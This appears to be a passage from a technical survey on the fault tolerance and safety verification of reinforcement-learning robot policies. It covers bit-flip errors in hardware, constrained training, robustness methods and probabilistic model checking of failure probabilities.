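Reducing the processor's power saves little energy directly, because the rotors use 93.5 per cent of the drone's power. It helps mainly because a cooler chip needs a lighter heatsink, which lets the drone fly faster and finish sooner. At a bit error rate of 0.025 per cent, BERRY still succeeded in 88.4 per cent of flights and used 15.6 per cent less flight energy than at the normal voltage. About a third of this saving doesn't depend on BERRY, since the voltage can drop some way before any errors appear. Compared with the lowest error-free voltage, the saving was 11 per cent. At much lower voltages, the drone took so many detours that it used more energy than at the normal voltage.

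Low-voltage errors stay in the same places, so each pattern of errors needs its own failure probability, as with a lasting sensor error. An average success rate of 88 per cent could mean that every drone fails on about one flight in eight, or that a few drones fail on almost every flight. The published averages do not distinguish between these cases, so an individual drone could be much more likely to fail than the average suggests.

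One remedy is to continue training the policy on the chip the drone will use. For a larger drone at a very low voltage, 6,000 such training steps raised the success rate from 63.8 to 84.8 per cent, close to the 85.2 per cent at normal voltage. The training used about as much energy as eleven flights. Because this training fits the policy to the chip's current pattern of errors, the benefit may shrink as the chip ages and new cells fail.

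### Larger robot policies

Newer robots often use much larger networks, some of which tolerate errors less well. *CREATE* examines an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. A language model with 7.9 billion weights plans the subtasks, and a controller with 61 million weights, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the individual actions. The researchers injected errors into the results of calculations rather than into stored weights. The controller's success rate dropped noticeably at a bit error rate of around 10⁻⁴, but the planner's collapsed near 2 × 10⁻⁸, a rate 5,000 times lower.

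The controller chooses a new action at every step, so it can correct its mistakes, but one bad plan misdirects the agent for many steps. The planner also contains a few very large numbers, and each of its layers rescales all its numbers using their common mean and spread. A single large error changes the mean and spread, which distorts every number in the layer. In one example, one error raised the mean from 5.36 to 9.93.

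Studies of other large models report very different effects from bit flips, and the number format probably explains much of the difference. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAVE*, report that three flips in neighbouring bits reduced an unprotected decision-making model's accuracy to below 5 per cent. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that robot policies with 8-bit weights performed almost normally after 300 random flips. A flip in an 8-bit weight can never produce a value like 10³⁸. Also, 300 flips are few for such models, equivalent to a bit error rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ in a policy with seven billion weights. Deliberately chosen flips do far more harm than the same number of random ones.

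These studies also don't measure safety directly. Zheng and colleagues counted a robot model's output as valid if the robot could physically carry out the action, so a reachable movement into a wall would count. Failing a task in Minecraft is not the same as causing an accident either. The recent work does show that an error rate that a small navigation network tolerates can make a language-model planner fail, so engineers have to test each part of a robot's software separately.

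### What protection costs

| Defence | What it misses | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Range check: skip or zero any value outside the normal range | errors within the range | under 3% more running time |
| Error-correcting memory: store extra check bits | several flips in one word, errors in calculations | 10–20% more memory, 2–3% slower |
| Three copies and a majority vote | the same error in two copies | three times the computation |
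| Error-aware training | errors unlike those in training | a second calculation at each update |

The range check adds little overhead because it ignores small errors. Suppose a network's weights lie between −20 and 20, and the check allows a 10 per cent margin. If one bit flips in a weight of 5, the check rejects the result if it is −123 but accepts it if it is 21. In the 2021 study by Wan and colleagues, such a check doubled the success rate in the grid and lengthened drone flights by 39 per cent. In *CREATE*, a circuit that sets out-of-range results to zero raised the planner's success rate on one task from 0 to 85 per cent at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵. The circuit took up 0.08 per cent of the chip's area. Zero is still the wrong value, so the method relies on the network tolerating it.

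Error-correcting memory restores the right value, but only while errors are rare. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data and can correct one wrong bit in each word of 72. The example network with 100,000 weights fills 12,500 such words. If flips are independent, the expected number of words with two or more wrong bits is:

| Bit error rate | Words that the memory cannot correct |
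|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.003 |
| 0.001 | about 30 |
| 0.01 | about 2,000 |

At the lowest of these rates, the check bits reduce the chance of a corrupted network from nearly 100 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. They are much less useful at the rates BERRY is designed for. A particle that flips several neighbouring bits at once also violates the assumption that bits flip independently.

Error-correcting memory does not protect the calculation itself. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes a test in which a proton beam struck a Google AI chip (a TPU). The chip gave wrong results without any warning from the error-correcting memory, and most of the errors came from the chip's logic and on-chip memory.

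Redundancy can catch such errors, but the extra hardware adds weight and uses power. The FRL-FI study estimated that, compared with a range check, three copies of the hardware would shorten the safe flight distance of a large simulated drone by 9.3 per cent and that of the small DJI Spark by 87.8 per cent. Running the network three times on the same chip avoids the extra weight, but all three runs read the same faulty memory cells.

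Detecting an error and repeating the calculation takes time, so the corrected action may reach the motors too late, which has the same effect as losing the command. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) therefore asks whether the system detects corruption before the robot acts on it, and whether a restart restores coherent control. It also notes that a watchdog, a timer that restarts a stalled program, may miss a program that keeps running but gives wrong outputs.

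Retraining large models with injected errors may cost too much, according to *CREATE*. Zheng and colleagues instead keep the calculations most sensitive to errors in a small, reliable part of the memory and check the rest, which slows the model by less than 9 per cent on average. They say this improves robustness but does not strictly guarantee correct results.

### Why a proof about the intended network is not enough

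A program that verifies a neural network uses the network's exact weights. It may prove, for example, that a drone's policy never commands low thrust near the floor. If eight bits flip, the chip runs a different network and the proof no longer applies. For the example network at a bit error rate of 0.00001, only about one chip in 3,000 has the exact weights that were verified.

The proof is still useful if corruption is rare. Over any given horizon,

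P(failure) ≤ P(corruption) + P(failure with the intact network)

where corruption means any error in the weights or calculations during the run. This bound pessimistically assumes that every corruption leads to a failure. If the proof limits the second term to 0.001 and error-correcting memory limits the first to 0.003, the failure probability is at most 0.004. Further protecting the memory would then do more for the guarantee than improving the policy. But the figure of 0.003 covers only stored weights, and the proton-beam test suggests that errors elsewhere on the chip can matter more.

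Another approach is to prove that the corrupted networks are safe too. The example network has 800,000 variants with one flipped bit and about 320 billion with two, so checking them one by one soon becomes impossible. A verifier could instead let every weight vary over all the values a flip can produce, but this range is so wide that the proof would probably fail. A range check narrows it, but the proof must then cover the network and the check together, including cases where the check replaces a corrupted value with zero instead of the correct value.

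## Why agents trained to a safety limit have little margin for noise

Many designers train agents under a safety limit so that the agents do not accept more accidents in exchange for more reward. The best policy under such a limit usually reaches it, which leaves no margin for disturbances that were absent from training.

### How constrained training works

Constrained training builds the expected-cost limit d into the agent's objective:

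maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

An MDP with such a limit is a *constrained MDP*. A common way to solve it is the *Lagrangian method*, in which the agent maximises

total reward − λ · (total cost − d)

Here λ is the penalty per unit of cost. The training algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it while the average cost is below d. If an agent stays well within the limit, λ falls and riskier behaviour becomes advantageous. This continues until the average cost reaches d or λ reaches zero.

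Other algorithms aim for the limit directly. After a violation, *CSPO* (2026) looks for the smallest policy change that brings the cost back to the limit. Because its estimates are noisy, it removes only a fraction of the excess at each update. With a limit of 5, a cost of 9 and a fraction of one half, the next update aims for a cost of 7. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also moves policies that are safely inside the limit towards it, because the best policies lie on the limit.

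### Why the best policy has no slack

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, explain why this leaves agents exposed. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some policy earns more reward than the best policy within the limit. They call it *tempting*. Its cost must be above d, since otherwise it would itself be the best policy within the limit.
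2. The agent may toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode and follow one of two policies until the end.
3. Suppose the best policy within the limit costs less than d. The agent could then follow the tempting policy in a small share of episodes, earn more on average and still meet the limit. This contradicts the assumption that the first policy was the best.
4. The best policy therefore costs exactly d, and a disturbance that adds any expected cost breaks the limit.

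For example, suppose the cost limit is 5. A careful policy earns a reward of 100 at a cost of 3, and a tempting one earns 150 at a cost of 23. An agent that follows the tempting policy in one episode out of ten and the careful policy in the rest has an average cost of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 23 = 5, exactly the limit, and an average reward of 105, more than the careful policy earns. It also concentrates much of its cost in a few episodes, the pattern that Tetteh and Fleming measured.

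The argument applies only when reward and safety conflict. They don't conflict for the hovering drone, which earns the most reward at a height of one metre, far from the floor. The bold robot on the ledge also lacks margin, but in its state. It is perfectly safe until the motor doubles a step.

### Which premises hold for random noise

The limit applies only to the average over episodes, with or without random disturbances, so this part of the argument does not change.

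The coin toss is mostly a convenience for the proof. Liu and colleagues note that in most environments the possible combinations of reward and cost have no gaps, so some ordinary policy has a cost of exactly d. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar result for the set of all policies that choose actions from the current state alone. A neural network of limited size cannot represent all of these policies, so the best one it can represent may have a cost below the limit.

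Random noise does not necessarily raise an agent's cost, and may even reduce it, for instance by making a car drive more slowly. Liu and colleagues assume worst-case errors, chosen by an opponent who will find a permitted reading that adds cost if one exists. When they had the opponent minimise reward instead, the agents' costs stayed below the limit in all four tasks tested.

Part of the argument still applies. If the errors are drawn independently at each step and the policy has no memory, the noisy agent behaves like one with perfect sensors that follows the averaged policy π̄ from the section on sensor noise. Training could also have produced π̄. If π̄ earns more reward than the best policy within the limit, it is a tempting policy and must break the limit. If it earns less, its cost may be above or below d and has to be calculated or tested.

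*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds a random term to the machine's motion at every step during training and takes the expected cost over that noise. An agent that meets the limit under these conditions already accounts for that noise, but the best such agent still has no margin for stronger noise.

### How much cost can errors add?

Liu and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the added cost, which depend on the smoothness of the policy, described by a number L. If two readings differ by e, the probability that the agent picks an action from any given set may differ by at most L·e. With L = 1 and e = 0.01, a misreading changes the agent's choice in at most 1 per cent of cases.

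For an error at a single step, they prove that

added cost ≤ 2·L·e · (p·c + γ·c / (1 − γ))

Here c is the highest possible cost of one step, γ is the discount factor, and p is the highest probability with which any action leads from the current state to an unsafe one. For errors throughout the episode, the bound is

added cost ≤ 2·L·e·c · (1/(1 − γ) + 4·γ·L·e/(1 − γ)²) · (p_max + γ/(1 − γ))

where p_max is the largest p of any state. Take L = 1, e = 0.01, c = 1, γ = 0.99 and an entry probability of 0.1. The one-step bound is 0.02 × 99.1, or about 2. The episodic bound is 0.02 × 496 × 99.1, or about 983. But the total discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, even if every step is unsafe, so the episodic bound says nothing. The error would have to be smaller than about 0.0025 for the bound to drop below 100.

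Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because it equals d when there are no errors, but it can still be far too high when there are errors. The main reason is that the proof assumes the maximum cost at every later step once the agent has made a mistake, which contributes 99 of the 99.1 in the second factor. Liu and colleagues also read p as a sign that agents should keep their distance from unsafe states, but reducing p from 0.1 to zero lowers the one-step bound only from 1.982 to 1.980.

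A simple comparison gives a better result. Imagine two copies of the robot that experience the same random events, one with sensor errors and one without. At each step they choose different actions with probability at most L·e, and until they do, their costs are identical. After that, the copy with errors incurs an average cost of at most p_max·c per step. Hence

added cost ≤ p_max·c · Σ γ^t · (1 − (1 − L·e)^(t+1))

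where the sum runs over all steps t from zero. With the same numbers, this is 0.1 × 50, or about 5. The distance from danger now matters in full, because halving p_max halves the bound. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves a similar estimate for planning with a slightly wrong model, and its bound also grows more slowly than the error.

p_max is rarely as low as 0.1. If speeding counts as unsafe, a car that is well over the speed limit will still be over it one step later, whatever it does, so p_max is 1 and the bound rises to 50. A calculation from L and e alone ignores the agent's ability to recover from its mistakes. These bounds also assume a policy with some randomness in its actions. If a policy always takes the same action for the same reading, even a slight change of action counts as a complete change, and L is infinite unless the policy ignores its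 readings. Developers who switch off the randomness after training therefore cannot use these bounds.

### What happened in the 2022 experiments

Liu and colleagues trained simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" with a Lagrangian method and a cost limit of 5. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for moving fast but incurs cost when it exceeds a speed limit or leaves its track. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. After training, Liu and colleagues added errors of up to 0.05 to each entry of the cars' observations and up to 0.025 for the other robots. The table shows the average cost per episode. The worst-case column gives the higher of the costs under two opponents, one that maximised cost and one that maximised reward.

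| Task | No errors | Random errors | Worst-case errors | Random errors, after training with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184 | 1.0 |
| Drone, Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79 | 1.2 |
| Ant, Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 121 | 2.0 |
| Car, Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 89 | 2.1 |
| Drone, Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24 | 7.3 |
| Ant, Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 81 | 3.7 |

Worst-case errors broke the limit in all six tasks. In three of them, the opponent that maximised reward did clearly more damage than the one that maximised cost, as expected if the most rewarding behaviour is unsafe. Random errors of the same maximum size broke the limit in four tasks and hardly affected the ants. Random errors are therefore much less harmful than worst-case errors, but they can still undo the result of constrained training.

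The boundary argument does not fully explain this, because four of the six agents had an average cost below 1.5 without errors, which left most of their allowance unused. More likely, these agents operated in states that were close to a violation. A car driving just below the speed limit has no cost, but a small error can push it over. In the Run task, random errors reduced the car's reward only slightly but raised its cost to the equivalent of one violation every twelve steps.

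Lowering the cost limit from 5 to 1 would not have helped that car, because its cost of 0.2 already met the stricter limit. Training it with a lower speed limit than the real one would have given it room for error.

### Training with noise

Training with random sensor errors is a simple remedy, as the last column of the table shows. Agents trained this way stayed below the limit in five of the six tasks when tested with the same errors. Without errors, their reward was at most 4 per cent below that of the ordinary agents in five tasks, but 25 per cent below for the ant in the Circle task.

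Liu and colleagues consider this remedy inadequate because the opponents still made the agents exceed the limit in every task. That objection is weak for a machine that faces only chance disturbances. A more relevant weakness is that the agents were tested with the same noise they were trained on. Real sensors also drift and freeze, and an agent trained with new errors at each step has no experience of such faults.

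Noise can also make training itself harder. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, train walking and running robots with the help of a separate recovery controller. It takes over whenever the robot leaves a region that the designer considers safe, and this region grows as training proceeds. For a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, they added Gaussian noise to every action and trained new agents at each noise level. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten training runs:

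| Noise (standard deviation) | Reward | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 ± 1,062 | 164 ± 211 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 ± 587 | 182 ± 267 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 ± 981 | 388 ± 329 |

Falls seem to double at the highest noise level, but results vary too much between runs for ten runs to confirm this. The difference of 224 falls is only 1.8 times its standard error. The loss of reward is much clearer, at 3.9 times its standard error. In a further test with noise of 0.20, training collapsed, with 1,659 falls and an average reward of 1,863.

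These falls occurred during learning, over 8 million time steps, so they do not give the failure probability of a fully trained agent. The experiment also does not show how an agent trained without noise would handle it later. It does show that designers cannot add unlimited noise during training as a precaution.

### Keeping many safe actions open

Another approach is to reward the agent for keeping its options open. *Entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its choices. It is zero if the policy always chooses the same action and ln n if it chooses equally among n actions. In entropy regularisation, the agent maximises

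expected reward + α · expected entropy

with both added up over time and discounted. The number α is the *temperature*. Researchers originally used this method to make agents explore more during training. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, argue that it also keeps the finished agent away from danger.

In one example, a robot moves on a grid beside a cliff. In an open cell, it can safely move in four directions, so the entropy can reach ln 4, or 1.39. Next to the cliff, only three directions are safe and the maximum is ln 3, or 1.10. This lower maximum makes cells beside the cliff less valuable to a robot that must avoid it. Cells that lead to them also lose some value, and the effect spreads outwards. As α rises, the robot's most likely path moves further from the cliff and takes longer to reach the goal.

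A real agent does not know in advance which actions are safe, so the designer adds a penalty for failure. The penalty has to grow with the temperature, because otherwise the bonus for random behaviour eventually outweighs it. Massiani and colleagues prove that with a large enough penalty, the policy's most probable action in each state is safe. Developers often switch off the randomness when they deploy an agent, so that it always takes this action.

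Researchers tested the effect of training temperature on agents that had learned to control two simulated machines without noise. The pendulum task rewarded leaning towards an angle that the motor was too weak to hold, which encouraged the agent to approach the point beyond which it could not recover. The other task gave a one-legged hopper a large penalty for falling. The researchers then added uniformly distributed noise to the actions and counted failures over 100 episodes at each setting. On both machines, agents trained at a higher temperature withstood stronger noise. Unlike training with noise, raising the temperature gave the agents some protection against a disturbance they had not encountered in training.

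The entropy bonus's protection against sensor errors is less certain. Liu and colleagues varied the bonus in a constrained method and found no benefit against opponents that deliberately falsify the sensor readings. For the car in the Run task, raising the bonus from 0.0001 to 0.1 increased the cost under the cost-maximising opponent from 42 to 168. These results are compatible with those for the pendulum and the hopper, which involved random action noise, a very different disturbance. Neither group tested the bonus with random sensor errors, which fall between the two. Massiani and colleagues also have no theorem linking the temperature to the amount of noise, so a designer has to find a suitable value by testing.

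### Training on whole sets of readings

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the policy itself less sensitive to errors. Their algorithm passes a box containing every reading within a distance ε of the true one through the network, where ordinary training passes one reading at a time. It then calculates a set guaranteed to contain all the resulting actions. This set is somewhat larger than the exact one, which would take too long to compute. Training penalises the width of the set, so the network learns to give similar actions for similar readings.

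The experiments used small tasks, including a drone that moves only up and down, and networks with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. A verification program calculated a lower limit on each agent's reward under any errors within the box. Agents trained on sets could be verified for errors up to nine times larger than the other agents could. Agents trained against individual opponents coped better with those opponents, but their verified results were no better than those of ordinary agents.

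The factor of nine is the best case, and it combines two effects. The agents react less to errors, and their small action sets make the verification program's estimates more accurate. In a navigation task, the program took 2 seconds to verify an agent trained on sets and 423 seconds to verify an ordinary one. Two of three other programs could not verify the ordinary agent at all, though an agent that cannot be verified would not necessarily fail in practice.

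The proof covers every sequence of errors inside the box, including a constant bias, which is an advantage over training with random noise. It does not cover Gaussian errors that fall outside the box, and it requires an exact model of the machine. Current verification programs also cannot handle complex simulated robots such as the hopper. Wendl and colleagues did not train their agents under a cost limit. An agent that keeps just below a speed limit would still need a margin, but a smaller one than before, because each error would change its actions less.

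### What a margin costs

All these methods can reduce the reward, and a large enough margin can make an agent useless. Some of the hoppers trained at high temperature stood still, which Massiani and colleagues call "arguably the most robust behaviour". Wendl and colleagues' most robust agent for the up-and-down drone reached its goal later than their other agents.

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of how much robust training reduces reward. Training against the cost-maximising opponent reduced the average cost under random errors to below 1.5 in all six tasks, but it also reduced the reward without errors by 10 to 56 per cent. With another method of robust training, a drone in the Run task earned a reward of 0.3 instead of 346. Its cost was zero, so it would have tied for the safest agent if the researchers had not excluded agents that earned less than 30 per cent of the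 ordinary reward.

Much of this loss of reward comes from training against an adversary. Training with random errors reduced the reward by at most 4 per cent in five of the six tasks, and was enough to meet the limit under those errors in all but one. Designers can therefore often gain a useful margin against random noise with little loss of reward, provided that the noise in training resembles the noise in service.

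How much reward an agent loses with a smaller safe region also depends on the robot. Daneshmand and colleagues kept the region small throughout training instead of letting it grow. With a region a quarter of the usual final size, a simulated ant fell 4 times, compared with 866 times under the growing region, but its reward dropped from 2,698 to 990. They call this result "very safe" but "useless". For a simulated Unitree Go1, a region half the usual final size reduced falls from 830 to 390 and reward by only 2 per cent.

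## Computing failure probabilities by model checking

An agent trained with a margin can still fail, and training does not measure how likely that is. *Probabilistic model checking* calculates this probability from a mathematical model of the machine. It accounts for every possible sequence of disturbances, including those too rare to turn up in a test. The result is exact if the model has a finite number of states. For continuous states, the methods in this section give an upper bound, and so far only over very short times.

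### From a policy to a Markov chain

A model checker needs the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the policy and a list of unsafe states. From these it builds the Markov chain of the closed loop, which this literature calls the *induced* chain. The failure probability within k steps then follows from the recursion already used for the robot on the ledge:

F(k, s) = Σ P_loop(s′ | s) · F(k − 1, s′)

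where F is 1 for every unsafe state and F(0, s) is 0 for every other state. The program works out all the values for k = 1, then for k = 2, and so on. If each state has two possible successors, there are over a million different histories of 20 steps, but the program needs only 20 passes through the list of states. For unlimited time, it solves a set of linear equations instead.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) shows how to build this chain for an agent that chooses its actions at random. The program starts at the initial state and gets the probability of each action from the network. It adds every state that these actions can lead to, then repeats this for each new state. In the paper's example, the agent chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from cell A to cell B with probability 0.2, which contributes 0.3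 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of moving from A to B. The model checker Storm then solves the finished chain. The network's size matters little because the program uses only its outputs.

They compared this with two simpler calculations. One assumes the agent always takes its most probable action, and the other ignores the agent and finds the highest failure probability any policy could produce.

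| Task and event | Most probable action only | Actual random policy | Any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crossing the road safely | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Avoidance: collision within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Crazy Climber: collision at any time | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In Crazy Climber, a game about scaling a wall, the agent never collides if it always takes its most probable action, but is certain to collide if it samples actions from the network's probabilities. Much of this difference is probably due to the lack of a time limit. Such networks usually give every action at least a tiny probability, so an agent that climbs forever will eventually make a fatal move. A failure probability for 1,000 steps would have been more informative.

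Random actions also make the chain larger. In Avoidance, the agent could reach 625 states when it always took the most probable action, and 15,625 when it followed its actual policy, which is every state in the environment model. The calculation took 22 minutes instead of 1.5 seconds, and building the chain took almost all of that time.

For a policy without memory, the same method also covers fresh sensor noise by using the averaged policy π̄ from the section on sensor noise. Permanent motor faults make the chain much larger because each state must record which joints have broken. For a robot with 12 joints, this multiplies the number of states by 4,096, or by 13 if the model allows at most one broken joint.

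### A trained agent that maintains bridges

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the tool of the same name to an agent that maintains three bridges. Each bridge has a condition rating from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). Every year, the agent chooses no work, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement for each bridge, within a budget that renews every four years. All three bridges start in good condition or better.

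Under the trained policy, the probability that at least one bridge fails within 20 years is 3.55 per cent, or about one in 28. Storm also calculated the lowest probability that any policy could achieve, which is zero, so all of the risk comes from the agent's decisions. Gross calls the result "slightly above the theoretical minimum", which understates the risk.

The chain had 27,856 states and about 227,000 transitions, compared with 156,579 states and 51 million transitions in the complete model. Building and solving the chain took 51 seconds.

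The tool can also alter the agent's observations and repeat the calculation. When the agent's input always indicated that the plan was in its last four years, the failure probability rose to 7.5 per cent. The agent had learned to spend less on maintenance towards the end, because a bridge that fails after year 20 does not reduce its reward. Rounding the observed condition of the first bridge to three levels left the probability almost unchanged, at 3.54 per cent. An engineer could use the same technique to find out how much a frozen or badly calibrated sensor would affect the failure probability.

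These figures are exact only for the model. Gross made up most of its deterioration rates, so the figures do not describe real bridges. COOL-MC also requires a policy without memory and a finite set of states and actions. Bridge conditions form a finite set because inspectors rate them on a ten-point scale, but a drone's height and speed can take any value.

### How MOSAIC handles continuous states

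The MOSAIC algorithm of Bacci and Parker addresses this problem for machines with continuous states and a few possible actions. When faults are the only randomness, the calculation is easy for a single known starting state. Each action either suffers a fault or does not, so after seven steps there are at most 2⁷ = 128 possible outcomes. But an engineer wants a guarantee for a range of starting states, which contains infinitely many points. MOSAIC therefore works with *boxes*, each of which gives a lower and an upper limit for every state variable. For the hovering drone, a box might contain all heights from 0.9 to 1.1 metres combined with all vertical speeds from −0.2 to 0.2 metres per second.

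1. **Find out what the agent does in the box.** For each action, the algorithm adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the agent chooses that action and positive where it does not. It then calculates limits on this output over the whole box. If the upper limit is negative, the agent always takes the action there, and if the lower limit is positive, it never does. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the box in half along its longest side and tries again with each half. This is a form of *branch and bound*.

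2. **Move each piece forward.** The algorithm applies the equations of motion to the limits of the box, a technique called *interval arithmetic*. If the drone hovers and a step lasts a tenth of a second, its height after one step is between 0.88 and 1.12 metres.

3. **Add the faults.** For each piece, the algorithm calculates a separate new box for every possible outcome of the fault model. If the motor doubles an action with probability 0.2, one new box contains the states after a single action and has probability 0.8. The other contains the states after two actions and has probability 0.2.

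4. **Repeat up to the horizon.** Any box that touches an unsafe state counts as a failure, and the algorithm does not follow it further.

The limits in step 1 are not exact because the algorithm approximates the network's many units that output max(0, x). If x can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, the algorithm only requires the output to be at least 0, at least x, and no higher than a straight line from 0 at x = −1 to 3 at x = 3. For x = 1, this allows any output from 1 to 1.5, although the true value is 1. Cutting the boxes into smaller ones gives tighter limits.

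The result is an MDP whose states are boxes. Its actions represent which piece of the box the machine is really in, not what the agent does. A model checker takes the worst case at every step to compute a maximum failure probability V(k, B) for each box B.

This maximum is never lower than the true failure probability F(k, s) of any state s in the box. With no steps left, F is 1 only if s is unsafe, and then V is 1 too. For longer horizons, suppose the claim holds for k − 1 steps. The state s lies in one of the pieces, where the agent takes the same action everywhere. Each fault outcome w has the same probability for s as for the piece, and takes s to a state inside the corresponding new box. Therefore

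F(k, s) = Σ f(w) · F(k − 1, s_w) ≤ Σ f(w) · V(k − 1, B_w) ≤ V(k, B)

where f(w) is the probability of outcome w, s_w is the state it leads to and B_w is the new box. The last step holds because V takes the maximum over all pieces, including the one that contains s.

The bound can be too high because a box may touch an unsafe state that the machine cannot reach. For instance, the drone's new box includes a height of 1.12 metres with a downward speed of 0.2 metres per second, although only a rising drone could be that high. The bound can also be too high because there may be no single starting state that produces the worst case at every step. MOSAIC reduces these errors by *refinement*. It splits the starting boxes whose bound is above the acceptable level and repeats the calculation for each part, until every bound is acceptable or the boxes reach a minimum size.

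### What MOSAIC achieved

Bacci and Parker tested the algorithm on two standard control problems: balancing a pendulum by pushing it left or right, and balancing a pole on a moving cart (cartpole). In both, a fault made the motor double each action with probability 0.2, and the agents had trained with this fault present. Their networks had three hidden layers of 64 units.

| | Pendulum | Cartpole |
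|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Horizon | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| Boxes in the model | about 160,000, or 225,000 after 50 refinements | up to about 75,000 |
| Running time | about 50 minutes | about 30 minutes |

For a large part of the pendulum's starting states, the upper bound on the failure probability was zero, so no combination of faults could make the agent fail within seven steps. Refinement enlarged this part. For cartpole, most bounds were close to zero, but a few starting regions had bounds as high as 0.33. Bacci suggests that the agent might need further refinement, depending on the safety required. The calculation may need refining instead, because without a lower bound MOSAIC cannot distinguish a dangerous starting region from a loose estimate.

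Seven steps also last only 0.14 seconds at cartpole's standard rate of 50 steps a second, so a pole that starts nearly upright has hardly any time to fall. Training episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. A bound of zero therefore proves only that the agent is safe for 0.14 seconds, which might also be true of a mediocre agent.

### Why the horizon is so short

According to Bacci, every attempt at a longer horizon on the pendulum ran out of time because the number of boxes grows exponentially. Each box breaks into several pieces, and each piece produces one new box for every fault outcome. If the pendulum's model had started from one box and grown by the same factor at each step, that factor would be about 5.5, and ten more steps would require about four trillion boxes. The alternative, listing every state to three decimal places, is even worse. Bacci could not take it beyond six steps because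 longer horizons needed more than five hours.

The recursion for finite models avoids this growth because different histories lead back to the same states, but boxes rarely coincide exactly. An algorithm can make them coincide by replacing a new box with an older one that contains it, but this loses information. Suppose, for the bold robot on the ledge, that the algorithm has already created a box containing cells 1 and 2. A step down from cell 2 leads to cell 1, which lies inside that box, so the algorithm replaces cell 1 with the whole box. The worst case can then have the robot back at cell 2 on the next step. The bound for three steps becomes 0.488 instead of the true 0.328, as if the robot faced the full risk at every step.

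More state variables also make the problem harder. Dividing each variable into ten intervals gives 100 boxes for the pendulum and 10,000 for cartpole. A drone that moves and turns freely has at least 12 state variables (three each for position, orientation, velocity and angular velocity), which gives at least a trillion boxes.

Merging does less harm when the question involves no probabilities. In another chapter of the thesis, Bacci checks only whether an agent without random faults can ever fail. Once all new regions lie inside old ones, the algorithm has found a set of states that the machine never leaves, so the proof holds for any length of time. With a limit of 300 seconds per agent, this method proved 20 of 22 cruise-control agents safe, but only 5 of the 22 when the observations could contain small errors. Bacci concludes that only a small fraction "remain safe", but the other 17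 may include safe agents for which the method was too imprecise or too slow.

If faults give the machine some chance of failing from every state, no such set exists, and the calculation needs a horizon again.

### Random policies and interval MDPs

MOSAIC requires an agent that always takes the same action in the same state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the approach to agents that sample their actions from a probability distribution. Such an agent may push left with probability 0.6 at one corner of a box of states and 0.7 at another, so the model gives each transition a range of probabilities, which makes it an interval MDP.

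To find the ranges, the algorithm calculates the lowest and highest score that the network can give each action within the box. Suppose the only two actions are "left", with a score between 1 and 2, and "right", with a score between 0 and 1. The network converts scores to probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. The probability of "left" is highest when its score is 2 and the score for "right" is 0, which gives e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. It is lowest when both scores are 1, which gives 0.5. If the range is too wide, the algorithm splits the box where sampled probabilities differ most clearly.

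Solving an interval MDP takes one extra calculation at each step, since the model checker must choose the worst probabilities that the ranges allow. It gives every successor its minimum probability and then hands out the remainder, starting with the most dangerous successor. For example:

| Successor | Failure probability from there | Permitted range | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe state | 1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.2 |
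| Near the edge | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Far from the edge | 0 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.3 |

The minimum probabilities add up to 0.45, which leaves 0.55 to distribute. The unsafe state receives 0.15, which brings it to its upper limit, and the state near the edge receives the other 0.40. The worst-case failure probability is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. Assigning the 0.55 in the opposite order gives the best case, 0.095.

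Bacci and Parker tested this method on three tasks, with a time limit of three hours. They used rectangular boxes and also octagons, which can follow slanted boundaries. These are some of their results:

| Task | Steps | Shape | Merging | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | rectangles | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | rectangles | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | octagons | yes | 0 | 33 |
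| Cruise control | 7 | rectangles, coarse | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons, fine | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

The rows for each task describe the same agent. The calculation with octagons proves that the ball agent cannot fail within 20 steps, so its bound of 0.63 comes entirely from the approximation. For cruise control, the coarse calculation overstates the risk by a factor of at least 20. A high bound from such a method is not evidence that an agent is dangerous, though a low bound does prove that it is safe for that many steps in the model.

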